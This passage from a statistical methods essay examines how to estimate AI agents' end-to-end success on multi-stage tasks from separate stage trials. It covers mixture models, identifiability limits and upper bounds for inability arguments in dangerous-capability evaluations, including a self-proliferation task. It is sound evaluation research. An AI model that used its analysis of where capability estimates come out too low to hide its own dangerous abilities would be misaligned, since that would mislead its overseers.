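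GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's own computer-use software, passed 82.8% of subtasks. If the subtasks were independent and equally hard, it would complete 0.828^12.6, or about 9%, of the tasks, but it completed 26.7%. The table gives the same calculation for three agents that used the benchmark's standard software. Their overall subtask rates are weighted averages of the published rates for six subtask types.

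| Agent | Subtasks passed | Product over 12.6 subtasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's software | 82.8% | 9% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard software | about 75% | about 3% | 11.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, standard software | about 58% | about 0.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4, standard software | about 45% | about 0.005% | 5.9% |

The product falls further below the true rate when the agent is weaker at subtasks. For the agent in the last row, it is too low by a factor of roughly a thousand. The weighted averages may be off by a few points, since the same method gives 86% for the first row instead of the published 82.8%, but an error of that size would not explain the difference.

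Differences in task length explain some of the gap between predicted and actual completion rates, because short tasks are easier to complete and the calculation treats every task as having 12.6 subtasks. But even if a quarter of the tasks had only five subtasks, assuming independence would give Kimi K2.5 a completion rate under 2%, far below the actual 15.6%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from single causes that affect several subtasks. Bedi and colleagues found that agents often avoided downloading and uploading files, or failed to write down details they needed later. Either habit can make several subtasks fail in one run. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6, running in its own computer-use software, completed 73% of equipment orders but only 25% of appeals against denied claims. Because the subtasks are checks on a single run, not stages tested separately,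 the table measures how strongly the parts of a run are linked. It doesn't show how well an evaluator would have done by testing each stage from a prepared start.

### Parts tested separately on the same task

Separate tests of different parts of the same task show a much weaker link. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) collects 57 tasks in which an agent reconstructs an image from scientific measurements, such as an MRI scan. In one of its tests, seven models wrote three code modules for each task: preparing the data, modelling the physics and solving for the image. The models received a correct prewritten plan, much as in a prepared start. A module passed only if every function in it passed its own test.

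Multiplying each model's three module success rates predicts that the seven models together would pass all three modules in about 45 of 399 cases, and they actually did so in 56. The gap of 11 suggests at most a small positive link between modules, because chance alone would often move such a count by six or seven, and by more when all the models attempt the same tasks. For the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted and actual counts were both 13 out of 57.

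Successes on functions within a module, by contrast, were strongly linked. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 83.7% of the functions for preparing data, and each task had about eight of them. If those successes were independent, the module success rate would be about 24%, but it was 75%. One reason is that a model that uses up its allowed attempts before producing any working code fails every function in the module at once. Chen and colleagues attribute 28% of failures to this.

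The difference between modules and functions suggests that a task's difficulty did not affect all its parts equally. A task with an unfamiliar physics model may still have data that is easy to prepare. If dangerous tasks are similar, most of the error in the multiplied estimate would come from what happens within a run rather than from the choice of instance. However, 57 imaging tasks are weak evidence for that.

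Whole-task results for Claude Opus 4.6 show another reason for the product to be too low. It produced a correct plan for 29 of the 57 tasks and correct modules for 13. Multiplying these two rates gives 11.6%, but the model completed 29.8% of tasks from start to finish:

| Separate tests | Correct plan | Incorrect plan |
|---|---|---|
| All modules correct | 5 of 7 tasks completed | 1 of 6 |
| Some modules incorrect | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

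Only 5 of the 17 completed tasks had passed the separate tests for both a correct plan and correct modules. The agent could run its code, see errors and revise it up to five times, and some reconstructions were good enough even with a simpler method than the reference. Because tasks could succeed without passing both tests, multiplying the two pass rates misses most of the successes.

### Does an early stage select better runs?

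Runs that pass the early stage may do well later because that stage selects for ability or because the later stages are easy. One way to tell is to help more runs through the early stage. If it selects for ability, the runs that needed help should do worse later than those that didn't.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this test, although its purpose was to find out where agents fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a randomly generated value on a small simulated network, carry out eight more actions and then use the value to reach its goal. For each of 92 versions of the network, the agent ran once without help, once with a hint about which protocol each service used, and once with an uninformative message of the same length.

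In the 87 pairs where both messages gave a valid result, the hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%. The additional runs then finished the task about as often as the others. Of the runs that found the value, 86 of 88 finished the task with the hint, and 56 of 57 did with the uninformative message.

This task showed no sign of selection, but nearly every run that found the value finished, so differences in ability had little chance to show. The finding might not hold where later stages are hard. It also did not carry over when Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The hint had the opposite effect, and finding the value no longer reliably predicted success.

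Other agents do worse at a stage when it is part of a full run. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) split the analysis of fruit-fly videos into seven stages, including tracking the flies, locating points on their bodies and comparing groups statistically. They ran four agents three times on each stage alone, and ran two of them three times on the full analysis with the instructions for all the stages.

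Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 passed the statistical comparison every time when it received correct inputs, but never passed it in the full analysis. Part of that drop came from errors in earlier stages. The code from the full runs passed in two cases out of three when it ran on correct outputs for all the earlier stages.

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both largely passed the stage that locates body points when given only that stage, but in the full analysis Claude Code passed it once in three runs and Codex never did. Bad inputs can't explain the drop, because Horstmann and colleagues graded the stage on separate test data. They found that agents in full runs trained their models for less time, left out useful steps and made basic formatting errors. Nearly half of the models the agents submitted for two of the stages did not follow the required format, so the researchers could not evaluate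 them.

The result suggests that success rates from separate trials can be too high, even when the trials start from a realistic state. An agent with one stage to do can give it all its attention and time, but in a full run it has to divide both between the stages. Separate trials miss this difference unless they start with the long context and reduced time allowance of a full run. Three trials per stage are too few to measure the size of the effect. The full analysis also doesn't test whether multiplying stage rates predicts overall success, because no agent ever passed the fly-tracking stage, even alone, so the product would have been zero, as was the actual success rate.

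### Failures that gather at one stage

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different agents fail at the same point in a task. Eight agents controlled simulated robots, and each agent tried each task once. One task, putting a tomato into a closed fridge, had three stages: opening the door, putting the tomato inside and closing the door. AI models labelled the stage at which each failed run went wrong.

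When two agents failed the same task using only the robot's sensors, they failed at the same stage 61% of the time on average. Drawing failure stages at random, according to how often agents failed at each point in other tasks, gave a baseline of 37%. For the three strongest agents, the figures were 56% and 31%. In one task, a robot had to catch a ball in a cup twice, and seven of the eight agents made the first catch but failed at the second.

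This shows that many tasks have one stage that is hard for most agents, but not that the stages are positively linked. When the hard stage differs between tasks, the product of pooled rates can be too high. Suppose one task has a 10% success rate at stage one and 90% at stage two, and another has the reverse. Each stage averages 50%, so the product is 25%, but if the stages are independent within each task, the agent completes each task only 9% of the time.

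Each agent attempted each task only once, so the experiment can't show whether runs of the same task differ. It does show that full runs give little information about later stages. In 65% of the tasks with a single most common failure stage, that stage was the first.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Each attempt at a whole task can also be treated as a stage. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, uses pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task, pass^k is the average of pᵏ. The end-to-end success rate of k stages that share one success probability has the same form. The multiplied estimate corresponds to the k-th power of the average p, and the difference between it and pass^k reflects how much p varies between tasks.

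Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded in all eight runs on 51% of the tasks (its pass^8), while the eighth power of its average success rate is 4.6%. A Beta distribution of per-task success rates with a mean of 0.68 and an intraclass correlation of 0.7 reproduces the 51% and predicts 26 tasks on which the agent never succeeds, close to the actual 28. The agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on most of the 150 tasks.

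Two other studies also show large differences between tasks:

- In the fruit-fly study, 73% of the combinations of agent and task gave the same verdict in all three trials. If half of all trials passed, and every combination had the same success rate, only 25% would agree. An intraclass correlation of about 0.6 would produce the observed agreement, although it includes differences between agents as well as tasks.
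- In the robot study, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 28% of tasks in one set of runs. The researchers then repeated the runs without telling the agent when it had succeeded. It solved about 31 of 188 tasks that it had failed before, or 16%. If every task had the same success rate, it should have solved about 53. The shortfall corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.4, but this is probably too high because withholding the success message may itself have lowered the success rate.

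These correlations describe whole runs on deliberately varied sets of tasks, so an evaluator can't use them as correlations between stages. In the imaging tasks, success on one module can tell us little about success on another. Collections of similar targets, such as networks set up in the same way, would probably vary less. On a single fixed target, differences between tasks can't contribute to the correlation. The closest measurements for that case are the within-game correlations from the household experiment, which range from 0.02 to 0.4 depending on the model and on what counts as a correct step.

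## What can mixture models correct?

When the relevant variation is between instances, such as easy and hard codebases, an evaluator can correct the multiplied estimate without a statistical model by multiplying the stage success rates within each instance and then averaging the products. Variation between runs on the same instance is harder to correct because testing each stage separately doesn't reveal it. A *mixture model* can partly correct for this variation. It assumes that each run or instance draws its success probabilities from a distribution, called the mixing distribution, which the evaluator fits to the data.

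### Multiplying within each instance

Suppose an evaluator tests the same M instances at each of k stages. Let fᵢⱼ be the fraction of stage-i trials that pass on instance j. The within-instance product is:

estimate = (1/M) × sum over instances j of f₁ⱼ × f₂ⱼ × … × fₖⱼ

On a given instance, each fraction equals the true stage rate on average. If the trials at different stages are independent, the product of the fractions averages p₁ⱼ × p₂ⱼ × … × pₖⱼ. Averaging over instances drawn at random from the population then gives the end-to-end rate, as long as nothing else varies between runs. In the codebase example, this gives the correct 34% instead of 25%.

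This works with any number of trials per stage, even one, but the evaluator has to use the same instances at every stage. An evaluator who tests stage one on ten networks and stage two on ten different networks can't compute the product, however many trials each network gets.

The method does not account for variation between runs of the same instance. If the earlier agent, which finds a good approach in one of 20 attempts, behaves the same way on every network, the product within each instance is still about 1/400, twenty times too low. Testing more networks makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

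This remaining error can matter. In Lin and colleagues' household experiment, steps within the same game still had a correlation of 0.035. If two stages with 5% success rates had that correlation, the true rate of passing both would be 1.7 times the product of their rates. At a correlation of 0.4, close to the highest they measured within a game, it would be 8.6 times the product.

### What happens when most counts are zero

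Suppose an agent passes each of two stages 5% of the time, and the evaluator runs ten trials per stage on each instance. Each stage has no passes on 60% of instances, so the product of an instance's two measured pass rates is zero on 84% of instances. On the other 16%, the product averages about 1.6%, although the true rate is 0.25% on every instance.

The average over all instances is still correct, but only if the evaluator keeps the instances with a zero. Dropping them gives 1.6%, which is six times too high. Replacing each fraction with (s + 1)/(n + 2), as DeepMind's uniform prior does, raises the average stage estimate from 5% to 12.5%, so the product is again 1.6%. Over five stages, this replacement would make the estimate about a hundred times too high.

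The method also adds noise. With 20 instances of equal difficulty, the typical error of the within-instance product is 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for the product of pooled rates. The noise grows when instances differ, because the result depends on which ones the evaluator included. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of five stages on one instance in ten, and 10% of the time on the others, so its true success rate is 5.9%. With 20 instances, the typical error is about 4 percentage points, and 12% of such sets contain no easy instance.

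### Three mixture models

A mixture model needs a *unit*, the thing whose latent factor stays fixed across several trials. The unit can be an instance or a run. Suppose a unit passes sᵢ of its nᵢ trials at stage i.

**Latent classes.** Each unit belongs to one of a few classes. Class c makes up a share w_c of all units and has its own success rate pᵢ_c at each stage. The probability of one unit's results is, up to a constant:

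sum over classes c of w_c × (product over stages i of pᵢ_c^sᵢ × (1 − pᵢ_c)^(nᵢ − sᵢ))

The evaluator estimates each class's share w_c and stage success rates p₁_c, …, pₖ_c by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values that make the results of all units together as probable as possible. The end-to-end rate is then the sum over classes of w_c × p₁_c × … × pₖ_c. Two classes can represent able and weak runs, or quick and careful plans that each help at one stage and hurt at another. This flexibility requires more parameters, and a model with two classes and five stages has eleven.

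**Beta-binomial.** Each unit has one success probability p for all stages, and p follows a Beta distribution. The probability of s passes in n trials is:

P(s) = C(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s trials out of n, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The evaluator fits only a and b, which takes little data, then computes the end-to-end rate with the earlier formula for E[pᵏ]. However, the model assumes that all stages are equally hard, and it cannot represent a factor that helps at one stage and hurts at another.

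**Random ability.** Each unit has an ability U drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its chance of passing stage i satisfies:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = αᵢ + σU

αᵢ measures how easy the stage is, and σ measures how much units differ. Educational testing uses the same kind of model, with exam questions in place of stages. Maximum likelihood estimation fits αᵢ and σ, averaging the probability of each unit's outcomes over U numerically. The end-to-end rate is the average of p₁(U) × … × pₖ(U) over the normal distribution of U. The model can include separate ability terms for the instance and the run, but estimating the run term requires repeated outcomes from the same run.

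### Why the average ability gives the wrong answer

Setting U to its average of zero in a fitted random-ability model and multiplying the resulting stage probabilities is worse than ignoring the variation in ability.

Suppose there are five stages with αᵢ = −2 and σ = 2. A unit of average ability passes each stage 11.9% of the time, so it passes all five 0.0024% of the time. The average success rate over all units is higher, 22.5%, because a few very able units raise it. Multiplying this rate across five stages gives 0.057%. The correct calculation raises the pass rate at each value of U to the fifth power and then averages the results, which gives 4.1%. Using the average ability therefore gives an answer about 1,700 times too low, and multiplying the average rates gives one about 72 times too low.

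### A fit step by step

In this invented example, an evaluator tests each of 20 codebases twice at each of five equally hard stages, for ten trials per codebase.

| Passes out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of codebases | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A beta-binomial fit that matches the mean and the variance takes a few lines:

1. **Mean.** There are 40 passes in 200 trials, so the mean of p is 0.2.
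2. **Mean square.** On a codebase with s passes, a fraction s(s − 1)/90 of all ordered pairs of trials passed both times. On average this fraction equals p². The values of s(s − 1) add up to 130, and dividing by 20 × 90 gives 0.0722.
3. **Variance and correlation.** The variance of p is 0.0722 − 0.2² = 0.0322, and the intraclass correlation is 0.0322/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.201.
4. **Parameters.** The correlation equals 1/(a + b + 1), so a + b = 3.97. Since a/(a + b) = 0.2, a = 0.79 and b = 3.17.
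5. **Check.** The fitted model predicts 6.3 codebases with no passes, 4.1 with one, 3.0 with two, 2.2 with three, 1.6 with four and 2.7 with five or more. The data have 6, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2.
6. **End-to-end rate.** The success rates among survivors are 0.200, 0.361, 0.468, 0.545 and 0.602, and their product is 1.11%.

Ten trials per codebase are enough to estimate the five-stage rate without choosing a mixing distribution. Milletarì and Kundu describe the estimator for repeated attempts at one task. It is the share of five-trial groups in which all five trials passed, which equals C(s, 5)/C(10, 5) for s passes. The simpler estimate, (s/10)⁵, is too high on average because the fifth power is convex, so random errors in s/10 raise the average of (s/10)⁵.

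| Method applied to the invented data | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|
| Product of pooled stage rates | 0.032% |
| Two latent classes (20% of codebases at 0.55, the rest at 0.11) | 1.07% |
| Beta-binomial | 1.11% |
| Share of five-trial groups that all passed | 1.23% |
| Average of (s/10)⁵ | 2.16% |

All the methods except the first account for differences between codebases, and the three that don't overstate the powers agree closely. But this agreement doesn't make 1.1% reliable, because only two codebases had five or more passes, and the one with eight supplies 56 of the 62 all-pass groups. Without that codebase, the direct estimate falls from 1.23% to 0.13%, and a refitted beta-binomial falls from 1.11% to 0.24%. If the fitted model is right, the standard error of the direct estimate is about 1.4 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

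Milletarì and Kundu warn that substituting the observed rate into the variance formula gives a standard error of exactly zero for a task with no successes. The success rates for six of the 20 codebases would then look certain after ten trials each.

### Tests of the beta-binomial on repeated attempts

Most real tests of mixture models concern pass@k, the chance that an AI model solves a problem at least once in k separate attempts, rather than chains of stages. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average of this over problems has the same form as the end-to-end success rate of k equal stages, with failures in place of passes. Forecasting the result of a thousand attempts from a few dozen is therefore like forecasting a long chain of stages from a few trials per unit.

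*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares a beta-binomial with two earlier methods for forecasting pass@k. One fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes. The other groups problems into bins by observed success rate and fits a Beta distribution to the bins. The data came from programming contests, competition maths and a set of harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. The forecasts used only a small part of these attempts.

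The beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the results of all 10,000 attempts. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%, and the binned method consistently forecast too few solved problems at large k. The comparison overstates the beta-binomial's own advantage, though, because Kazdan and colleagues also gave it better data. Their method assigns new attempts to the problems with the fewest successes so far, while the other methods spread attempts evenly. They write that the effect of this sampling rule is hard to isolate on their real datasets.

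They also assume that attempts at a problem are independent and have the same probability of success, which excludes agents that learn from earlier failures. They state that their forecast need not approach the truth even with unlimited attempts, because a Beta distribution may not match the real spread of success probabilities.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, examined how large that mismatch can be. They used published records of 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate the results of a 64-attempt-per-problem evaluation without sampling noise. From those results, they forecast the share of problems that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

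| Problems and model | Beta-binomial forecast | Estimate from 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 72% | 68% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.001% | 0.21% |

The first three forecasts are somewhat too high, but the last is about 200 times too low. One of the 127 GSM8K problems had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while the rate for every other problem was above 20%. A Beta curve that fits the other 126 problems puts almost no weight near zero, where this problem lies.

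A single unusually easy target can cause the corresponding problem for stages. Suppose an agent passes each of five stages 10% of the time on 99 networks out of 100, and 95% of the time on the remaining network. The true average end-to-end rate is 0.77%. A Beta distribution with the right mean and variance gives 0.04%, about 19 times too low. That is much closer than the multiplied estimate of 0.0015%, but still badly misleading.

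### What the counts cannot determine

Data *identify* a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Stage trials often do not identify the end-to-end rate, and then no model can recover it from the data alone.

The worst case is one trial per unit, where each new run attempts a single stage on a new instance. The data then identify only the average success rate of each stage. Beta(0.2, 0.8), Beta(2, 8) and Beta(200, 800) all predict that 20% of such trials pass, so the data cannot distinguish them, but they imply five-stage success rates of 5.9%, 0.30% and 0.033%. Software will usually still return an estimate. In a Bayesian fit, the estimated correlation comes from the prior, and a maximum-likelihood search stops near its starting point.

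With n trials per unit, an evaluator can learn only the first n *moments* of the mixing distribution, E[p], E[p²], …, E[pⁿ]. The chance of s passes in n trials is the average of C(n, s) × pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ over units, which expands into powers of p no higher than pⁿ. Two distributions that share these moments therefore give each count the same probability, so testing more units cannot distinguish them. Predicting success on a task with k equal stages requires E[pᵏ], the k-th moment. Singh and Singh prove the equivalent result for repeated attempts and conclude that testing more tasks makes estimates of the known moments more precise, but learning new moments requires more attempts per task.

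Two distributions of p can produce the same trial results but very different success rates over many stages. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one population, while in a second population half the units have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. With three trials per unit, 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes are equally likely in both populations. Over ten stages, the first population succeeds 9.1% of the time and the second 4.7%. Over 50 stages, the rates are 2% and less than 1 in 250,000.

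One exception is when every unit has exactly the same p. The variance calculated from the first two moments is then zero, which determines the higher moments. Singh and Singh also found that when one problem is far harder than the rest, 64 attempts per problem can determine the forecast almost exactly. More often, a wide range of forecasts remains possible. For Llama-3-70B on the MATH problems, the results of 16 attempts per problem are consistent with anything from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrinks to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

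### Five stages and two known moments

In the earlier case of five equal stages with a mean success rate of 0.2 and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, multiplying gives an end-to-end rate of 0.032% and the Beta distribution gives 1.09%. E[p²] is 0.04 + 0.032 = 0.072. If an evaluator knows only the mean and E[p²], the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 0.34% to 4.8%.

The lower end is 0.2 × 0.36⁴ = 0.34%. Units that pass stage one have an average p of E[p²]/E[p] = 0.072/0.2 = 0.36, so by Jensen's inequality they pass the remaining four stages at least 0.36⁴ = 1.68% of the time. The end-to-end rate equals this limit if all survivors of stage one have the same p, which happens when five ninths of the units have p = 0.36 and the others have p = 0. This mixture has the required mean of 0.2 and mean square of 0.072.

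For the upper end, follow the units that fail stage one. The chance that a unit fails somewhere in the five stages is:

1 − p⁵ = (1 − p) × (1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴)

On average, 80% of units fail stage one. Each unit fails with probability 1 − p, so the average p among those that fail is (0.2 − 0.072)/0.8 = 0.16. The sum 1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴ is convex, so its average among these units is at least its value at 0.16, which is 1.190. The chance of failing at least one stage is then at least 0.8 × 1.190 = 95.2%, and the end-to-end rate is at most 4.8%. The rate reaches this limit if one unit in 21 always succeeds and all the others have p = 0.16.

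In one of these two extreme populations, no attempt or target passes a stage more than 36% of the time, while in the other nearly 5% are certain to succeed. The difference matters for safety, but two trials per unit are not enough to distinguish the populations.

More trials per unit narrow the range quickly in this example. The table shows the range that remains possible if the true distribution is Beta(0.8, 3.2), which has the assumed mean and correlation, and the evaluator tests an unlimited number of units.

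| Trials per unit | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.84% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 1.06% | 1.17% |
| 5 | 1.09% | 1.09% |

Finite data widen these ranges, because the evaluator only has estimates of the moments. Singh and Singh give a simple bound that allows for this, restated here in terms of stages. If q is the true share of units that pass all n trials, the k-stage rate lies between q^(k/n) and q for any k of at least n. With two trials per unit and q = 7.2%, the five-stage rate lies between 0.14% and 7.2%. An evaluator can compute an ordinary confidence interval for q, raise its lower end to the power k/n and keep its upper end. The resulting range is wide because it uses only one number from the data, but the evaluator doesn't have to specify a mixing distribution.

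Singh and Singh recommend separately reporting direct estimates, the range the data allow and any fitted model's forecast. A report on a capability evaluation with two trials per unit would give the beta-binomial forecast of 1.09% and the allowed range of 0.34% to 4.8%.

### Which trials to run

Trials are most useful when they share a latent factor across stages. If instances differ, the evaluator should test every stage on every instance, even if that means fewer trials per stage. One trial of each stage on each instance is enough to estimate the average product of the stage success rates, so a mixture model then helps only by reducing noise.

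Extra trials on the same instance soon add little information. With p drawn from Beta(0.8, 3.2) and five stages, two trials per stage on one instance are about as informative as 2.5 full runs on different instances. Even unlimited trials on one instance are only as informative as about six full runs. If failing runs use up their whole allowance, ten stage trials use slightly fewer resources than 2.5 full runs. If failing runs stop at once, a full run attempts only 1.3 stages on average, so full runs give more information for the same resources. Much of the apparent saving from stage trials came from assuming that the stages are unrelated.

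Measuring differences between runs of the same instance requires results from several stages of the same run. If a full run is too expensive, each run can attempt a block of consecutive stages. In a task with five equally hard stages, the shares of runs that pass the first one, two and three stages of a block estimate the first three moments of p. In the example above, blocks of three would narrow the range to between 0.84% and 1.9%. This is a best case, because real stages are rarely equally hard and a block may have to begin from a prepared starting point.

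Saved states offer another way to measure differences between runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator saves the states of 100 runs that passed stage one on a single network and continues each state twice. Of the 200 continuations, 60 pass stage two, and both continuations pass for 20 of the 100 states. If every state had the same 30% chance of success, both would pass for only about nine. From the 20 states where both passed, the estimated mean square of the chance of success is about 0.20, so its variance is about 0.20 − 0.30² = 0.11 and the intraclass correlation is about 0.11/0.21 = 0.52. With one continuation per state, the evaluator could have estimated the 30% average but not the variance.

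The same numbers can be used to divide a budget between producing saved states and running continuations from them. Let τ² be the variance in success rate between saved states, here 0.11, and s² the average variance of one continuation's outcome from a given state, here 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If producing a saved state uses c times as much of the budget as one continuation, about √(c × s²/τ²) continuations per state give the most precise estimate of the stage-two rate. If c is 10, that is about three, after which it is better to produce another saved state.

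To measure how strongly success at stage one is linked to success at stage two, an evaluator can save each run's state soon after the run settles on a plan, then continue several copies of that state through both stages. Copies of the same state share a plan, so the variation in success between groups of copies shows how much end-to-end success depends on the plan. Continuing runs only from the end of stage one reveals differences in the states they left behind, but not how strongly success at the two stages is linked.

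Concentrating trials on the right instances also helps. Kazdan and colleagues show that, when forecasting k repeated attempts from a large number of trials on a fixed set of problems, the best number of trials for each problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹). This favours the hardest problems. For k stages, p and 1 − p swap, so the rule favours instances the agent nearly always passes. With five stages, an instance with p = 0.9 should get about 6,600 times as many trials as one with p = 0.1.

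Nobody knows p in advance, so the evaluator needs a first round of trials to find the promising instances. Reusing those trials in the estimate can bias it, because an instance that did badly by chance gets no further trials to correct its low score. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can use the first round only to decide how many trials each instance gets in a second round, give every instance at least one new trial per stage, and compute the within-instance products from the second round alone.

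## What can be claimed from failed stage trials when runs may differ?

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a dangerous task. This *inability argument* needs an upper limit on the end-to-end success rate, so an estimate that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe. Multiplying stage rates usually gives too low an estimate when runs differ in ability. The problem is most serious for a *clean sheet*, a record of stage trials with no successes. A clean sheet can be weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because the upper limit an evaluator can draw from it depends mostly on what they assume about differences between runs.

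### One record, two limits

In DeepMind's 2024 evaluation, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten trials at each of the four stages of "Implement paper", a task that tested whether an agent could help itself to spread. The DeepMind team used these results and independent uniform priors to derive the limit of 1 in 2,700 mentioned earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues later reanalysed the same results.

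An evaluator can also derive a confidence limit from the forty failures. They calculate the probability of seeing forty failures under each set of assumed success rates and reject any set for which it is below 2.5%. The highest end-to-end rate among the remaining sets is the 97.5% upper limit.

Suppose every run has the same fixed probability pᵢ at stage i and nothing carries over between stages. The rates that survive the test satisfy:

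(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰ ≥ 0.025

The end-to-end success rate is p₁p₂p₃p₄, which is largest under this constraint when the four probabilities are equal. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 0.0881, so the upper limit for a full run is 0.0881⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

The product peaks when each stage has a success rate of 8.8%, but a single stage's rate could be higher. It could be 31% if the other three were zero, but then no run would finish. With 18% at stage one and 5.5% at each of the others, the product is about 1 in 33,000.

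Now suppose that a share r of runs passes every stage and the remaining runs pass none. Each stage trial draws a new run, so it fails with probability 1 − r, whichever stage it tests. The shares that survive the test satisfy:

(1 − r)⁴⁰ ≥ 0.025

This again gives r ≤ 0.0881, but r is now the end-to-end success rate, so the limit on that rate is 8.8%, about 1,500 times higher than before. Forty failed full runs would give the same limit, since each also fails with probability 1 − r. Stage trials still use fewer resources to reach that limit if a failing full run uses up its whole allowance, because forty stage trials then use as much as ten full runs, which would only give a limit of 31%.

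The more failures there are, the larger the ratio between the limits under the two assumptions. With a hundred failures at each stage instead of ten, the limit for fixed probabilities falls by a factor of about 8,500, to about 1 in 140 million, while the limit for the all-or-nothing agent falls by a factor of about ten, to 0.9%.

The Bayesian calculation depends on the same assumption. With independent uniform priors, a failure at stage one doesn't change what the evaluator believes about stage two. If the evaluator instead puts one uniform prior on the share r, the forty failures give a 97.5% upper limit of 8.6%, more than 200 times the reported 1 in 2,700.

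### A cap after every history

The October 2026 paper, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, sets out a condition under which multiplying is safe. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues mainly study campaigns of many attempts, and how the risk grows when a failure erases more or less of the agent's progress, but their condition also covers a single run. It has three parts:

- The agent must pass the stages in order, with no skipped stages and no alternative routes.
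- Every attempt uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
- The transport assumption described earlier holds, so no history gives the next attempt a higher chance of success than the stage trials measure.

The third part makes the multiplied limit valid. Each factor in the chain rule is the success rate at one stage among the runs that reach it, which is an average over the histories that lead there. If no history gives stage i a success rate above pᵢ, the average can't exceed pᵢ either. When this holds at every stage, the end-to-end rate can't exceed the product of the pᵢ.

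A cap on average success rates is not enough, as their Example B.2 shows. In this earlier case, the agent's one good approach works at both stages. Both average rates are correct, but an agent that has passed stage one is certain to pass stage two, so the cap fails in the runs that reach stage two.

Stage trials can't show this, because each one starts from a prepared state with no history of earlier success. The paper lists a shared hidden cause as one way the condition can fail, and warns that readers may misuse such limits as unconditional safety claims.

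Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to DeepMind's record and find that 166 complete runs would together have less than a 1% chance of producing a success. If 8.8% of runs can pass every stage, a single run already has more than a 1% chance of success.

### Testing parts of a nuclear protection system

Engineers who assess safety software face the same problem with success and failure exchanged. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) ask what failure-free tests of separate components imply about a system that can't be tested as a whole, when nobody knows how strongly the components' failures overlap. Two British nuclear power stations, Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, had such a system. Testers there had the hardware for only one component of the computerised protection system.

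They conclude that, for a system that fails only when all its components fail, component tests count exactly as much as whole-system tests. If N tests all pass, the upper limit on the system's failure probability is about ln(1/α)/N, where α is 0.025 for 97.5% confidence. This limit is the same however the evaluator divides the N tests between components.

An agent's task has the same structure, with passing a stage corresponding to a component failing. For forty failed stage trials, the formula gives ln(40)/40, or 9.2%, which slightly overestimates the exact value of 8.8% derived above.

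The all-or-nothing agent is the worst case for any kind of dependence between stages, provided that the trials measure the right average rates. An agent can't pass all four stages more often than it passes any one of them, so if the end-to-end rate is R, each stage rate is at least R. The chance that all forty trials fail is then at most (1 − R)⁴⁰, which is below 2.5% whenever R exceeds 8.8%.

The method also covers alternative routes. In a system that fails when any two of three different components fail, the limit depends on the pair with the fewest tests. Compared with the limit from 3,000 whole-system tests, it is 1.5 times as high with 1,000 tests on each component, and 15 times as high with 100, 100 and 2,800 tests. For an agent, the limit depends on the least-tested route to the goal. If an agent could finish "Implement paper" without stage three, only thirty of the forty failures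 would count against that route, and the limit would rise to 11.6%.

The 8.8% also depends on the assumption that trials start from the states the agent would meet in use, as tests of nuclear software must. The assumption is easy to defend for a reactor protection system, because operators reset it after each shutdown and the software always starts from the same state. But an agent starts stage three from whatever state its earlier work has created. A run that would have succeeded with its own code may fail when it has to continue from code that a human wrote.

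Only ten of DeepMind's forty trials, those at stage one, started where a full run starts. All ten failed, which puts an upper limit of 31% on the success rate of a full run. Forty failures at stage one would have lowered the limit to 8.8% without any assumption about prepared starts, but the evaluator would still have to know that no run can skip that stage.

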